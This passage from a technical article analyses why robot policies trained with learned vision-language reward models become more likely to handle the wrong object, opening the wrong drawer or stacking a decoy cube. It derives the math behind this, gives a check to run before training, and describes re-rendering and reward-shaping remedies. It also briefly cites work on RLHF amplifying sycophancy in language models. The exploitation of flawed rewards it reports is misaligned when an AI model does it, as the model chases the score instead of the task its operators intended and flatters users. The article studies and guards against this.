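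On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539. The first figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which usually made little progress and were easy to recognise. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so the overall figure is

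$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 = 0.850.$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have dropped to 0, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In the second drawer layout, Robometer did tend to score wrong-object failures above successes. Its AUROC was 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.813 against all failures.

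To test whether Robometer used the name of the drawer, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to videos of the middle drawer opening, averaging 0.75 against 0.60. It recognised the action in the instruction but not which drawer it meant. The mismatched instructions in its training data came from different tasks, which often differ in the action or the scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

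An accurate reward model can raise task success and still make one particular failure more common. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of policies trained with it. They measured performance by task success, which also rose in the drawer experiment, so their finding doesn't contradict these results.

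### The exponential rule

A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole episode, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence as a sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

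$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau) \ln \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{\pi(\tau)}.$$

The numerator becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its total, $Z$. With $\pi^*(\tau) = \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta} / Z$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the frequency of each episode by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for the full sequence of states an agent passes through.

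The table applies the rule to the drawer figures, with every episode of one kind given the same score and the strength of training, $1/\beta$, set to 1. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for the rest.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 23% |
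| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 58% |

The products add up to 1.41, and dividing each by 1.41 gives the last column. At strength 2, the shares become 30% for success and 23% for wrong-object failures. The trained policies reached 27% for success and 25% for wrong-object failures.

Success has the highest score, but wrong-object failures also become more common, because both replace low-scoring failures. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average over all episodes. Wrong-object failures have a mean reward of 0.61, and the average over all episodes is 0.32. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. It traces the excess reward to raters who prefer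 agreement, but the condition holds whether the error comes from raters or from a pretrained model. Scoring errors therefore matter most when they favour one kind of outcome, since errors that shift every outcome's mean score by the same amount don't change which outcomes weak training favours.

When training is strong, the episodes with the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues showed this by keeping the diffusion policy fixed and training only a selector, which picked one of 24 noise sequences for the policy to start from. In two of these runs, the selector settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Checking the success rate would have caught the problem in these runs.

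The rule describes the main experiments only approximately. Their training algorithm limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the starting policy. Training can also create new behaviour, whereas the rule can only change the frequency of behaviour the policy already produces. Luo and colleagues applied the rule to the 512 individual episodes, choosing the strength that matched the observed gain in reward. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The observed increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. Because they used the finished runs to set the strength, this tests the balance between the two outcomes but does not forecast their size.

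### A check before training

The direction of the change depends only on the starting policy's episodes and their scores, so an engineer can predict it before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the episodes with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to rise if their mean score is higher than that of the episodes they could replace.

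The check took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a physical robot a person can label the videos.

Choosing the right comparison in the last step requires knowing something about the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode, so the comparison is with the mean score over all of them. The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the target, and the comparison is with the mean score of correct stacks.

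When the decoy cube was almost the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would rise if the decoy was in the favoured position, but not if the cubes swapped places. It also predicted no rise if the policy trained on both the near-red decoy and an easily distinguished blue one. In the first case, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they disappeared and success rose to more than 80%.

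The table lists all nine predictions. An asterisk marks the two that Luo and colleagues made after training. The re-rendered rewards are part of the repair described below.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, comparison | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
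| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
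| Stacking, decoy in favoured position, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions held when judged against control runs trained on a true task signal. For example, the small rise in the re-rendered drawer runs was no larger than the rise in the control runs that used the completion signal.

The check's nine correct predictions out of nine are limited evidence, because the studies used only two tasks and three starting policies. The predictions also depend heavily on which episodes are used for comparison. If Luo and colleagues had compared stacking scores with the average over all episodes, the check would have wrongly predicted a rise in two layouts. If they had compared drawer scores only with successes, it would have missed the rise in the first drawer study. On a new task, an engineer who misunderstood how the policy chooses between objects could get the wrong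 answer. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

### Putting the other objects back

The drawer policy earned reward by moving an object the instruction did not name. Luo and colleagues removed that reward by changing the images Robometer received. After each episode, the simulator restores the eight moments Robometer scores, puts every unnamed object back where it started, and renders the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so Robometer gives a low progress score. The middle drawer, which the instruction named, stays as the robot left it.

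On the starting policy's drawer episodes, the mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In three training runs on the new scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, similar to the results with the completion signal. In the stacking layout where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, those stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies from ordinary Robometer training, and the success rates were about the same.

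Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Simpler remedies also failed:

- Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm cut drawer successes from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes, because successful robots usually nudged another drawer too.
- Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction ranked wrong-object failures above successes.
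- Training for less time only reduced the size of the error, since wrong-object failures grew along with the distance from the starting policy.

A classifier trained on 384 labelled episodes raised success by 15.8 points in the second drawer layout without increasing wrong-object failures. However, this approach requires a person or another system to label the episodes.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore earlier states and a list of the objects named in each instruction. If a robot practises in a real kitchen, its recorded images can't be re-rendered with a drawer back in its earlier position, although image editing might offer a substitute. Re-rendering would probably also miss some related errors, such as those in RRM-Bench-1K where robots put the right product in the wrong basket. Resetting the unnamed objects would leave the product in that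 basket, so the images would hardly change.

### Using the learned score only as a bonus

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, by Müller and Kudenko, introduces a safeguard that doesn't require knowing which mistake the reward model makes. Their method, VLM-PBRS, learns a score from VLM labels and uses it only for potential-based shaping, as Krack and colleagues did with their score. At each step, the policy receives the true task reward plus the shaping bonus $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the learned score, or potential.

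Adding up the discounted bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential at the end of the episode is set to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the bonuses change every policy's expected total by the same amount. Whichever policy was best under the true reward is still best.

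Suppose a VLM confuses the two drawers, so that opening either one raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.8. Ignoring the discount, the robot gets a bonus of 0.6 for opening a drawer and loses 0.8 when the potential drops to zero at the end, for a total of −0.2. Opening the middle drawer, which is the correct one, also brings a true reward of 1, so its total is 0.8. A robot that does nothing also gets −0.2, so it gains nothing by opening the wrong drawer. If the potential did not drop to zero at the end, the robot would get 0.6 for opening the wrong drawer and 0 for doing nothing, and the policy would again be rewarded for the mistake.

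The same sum shows why the method needs a true task reward. Without one, every policy in this example earns −0.2, so there is nothing to learn. The task reward also has to be correct. If a success detector accepts the wrong drawer, shaping preserves that error.

Müller and Kudenko tested the guarantee with a simulated labeller on a door-opening task, using 20 runs per setting. Even when every label was wrong, the policy eventually learned the task, though it started more slowly than with the true reward alone. Labels that were at least 60% correct made learning faster. They also tested three tasks in a simulated kitchen, using labels from an 8-billion-parameter VLM that was right on 60% to 75% of pairs. VLM-PBRS did better than the success signal alone on all three. Adding the learned score directly to the success signal, without shaping, interfered with learning to turn a knob and flip a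 light switch.

VLM-PBRS requested 20 labels every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 over a million steps, which is half the rate in the original RL-VLM-F experiments. On Meta-World, requesting ten labels each time worked about as well, but five worked worse.

The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, not the one a robot finds in limited time. A misleading bonus can still send the robot to the wrong drawer for much of its practice, and the true reward can correct this only after the robot has received it. Shaping is most useful when the true reward is reliable but too rare to learn from. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the completion signal worked well alone, so a learned bonus might have added little.

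In simulation, the two safeguards have similar requirements, because a simulator that can put objects back usually also records whether the drawer is open. Re-rendering saves the work of writing a success test for each task. On a physical robot, shaping is more practical than re-rendering if a sensor can detect success or the robot learns quickly enough for a person to judge every episode.
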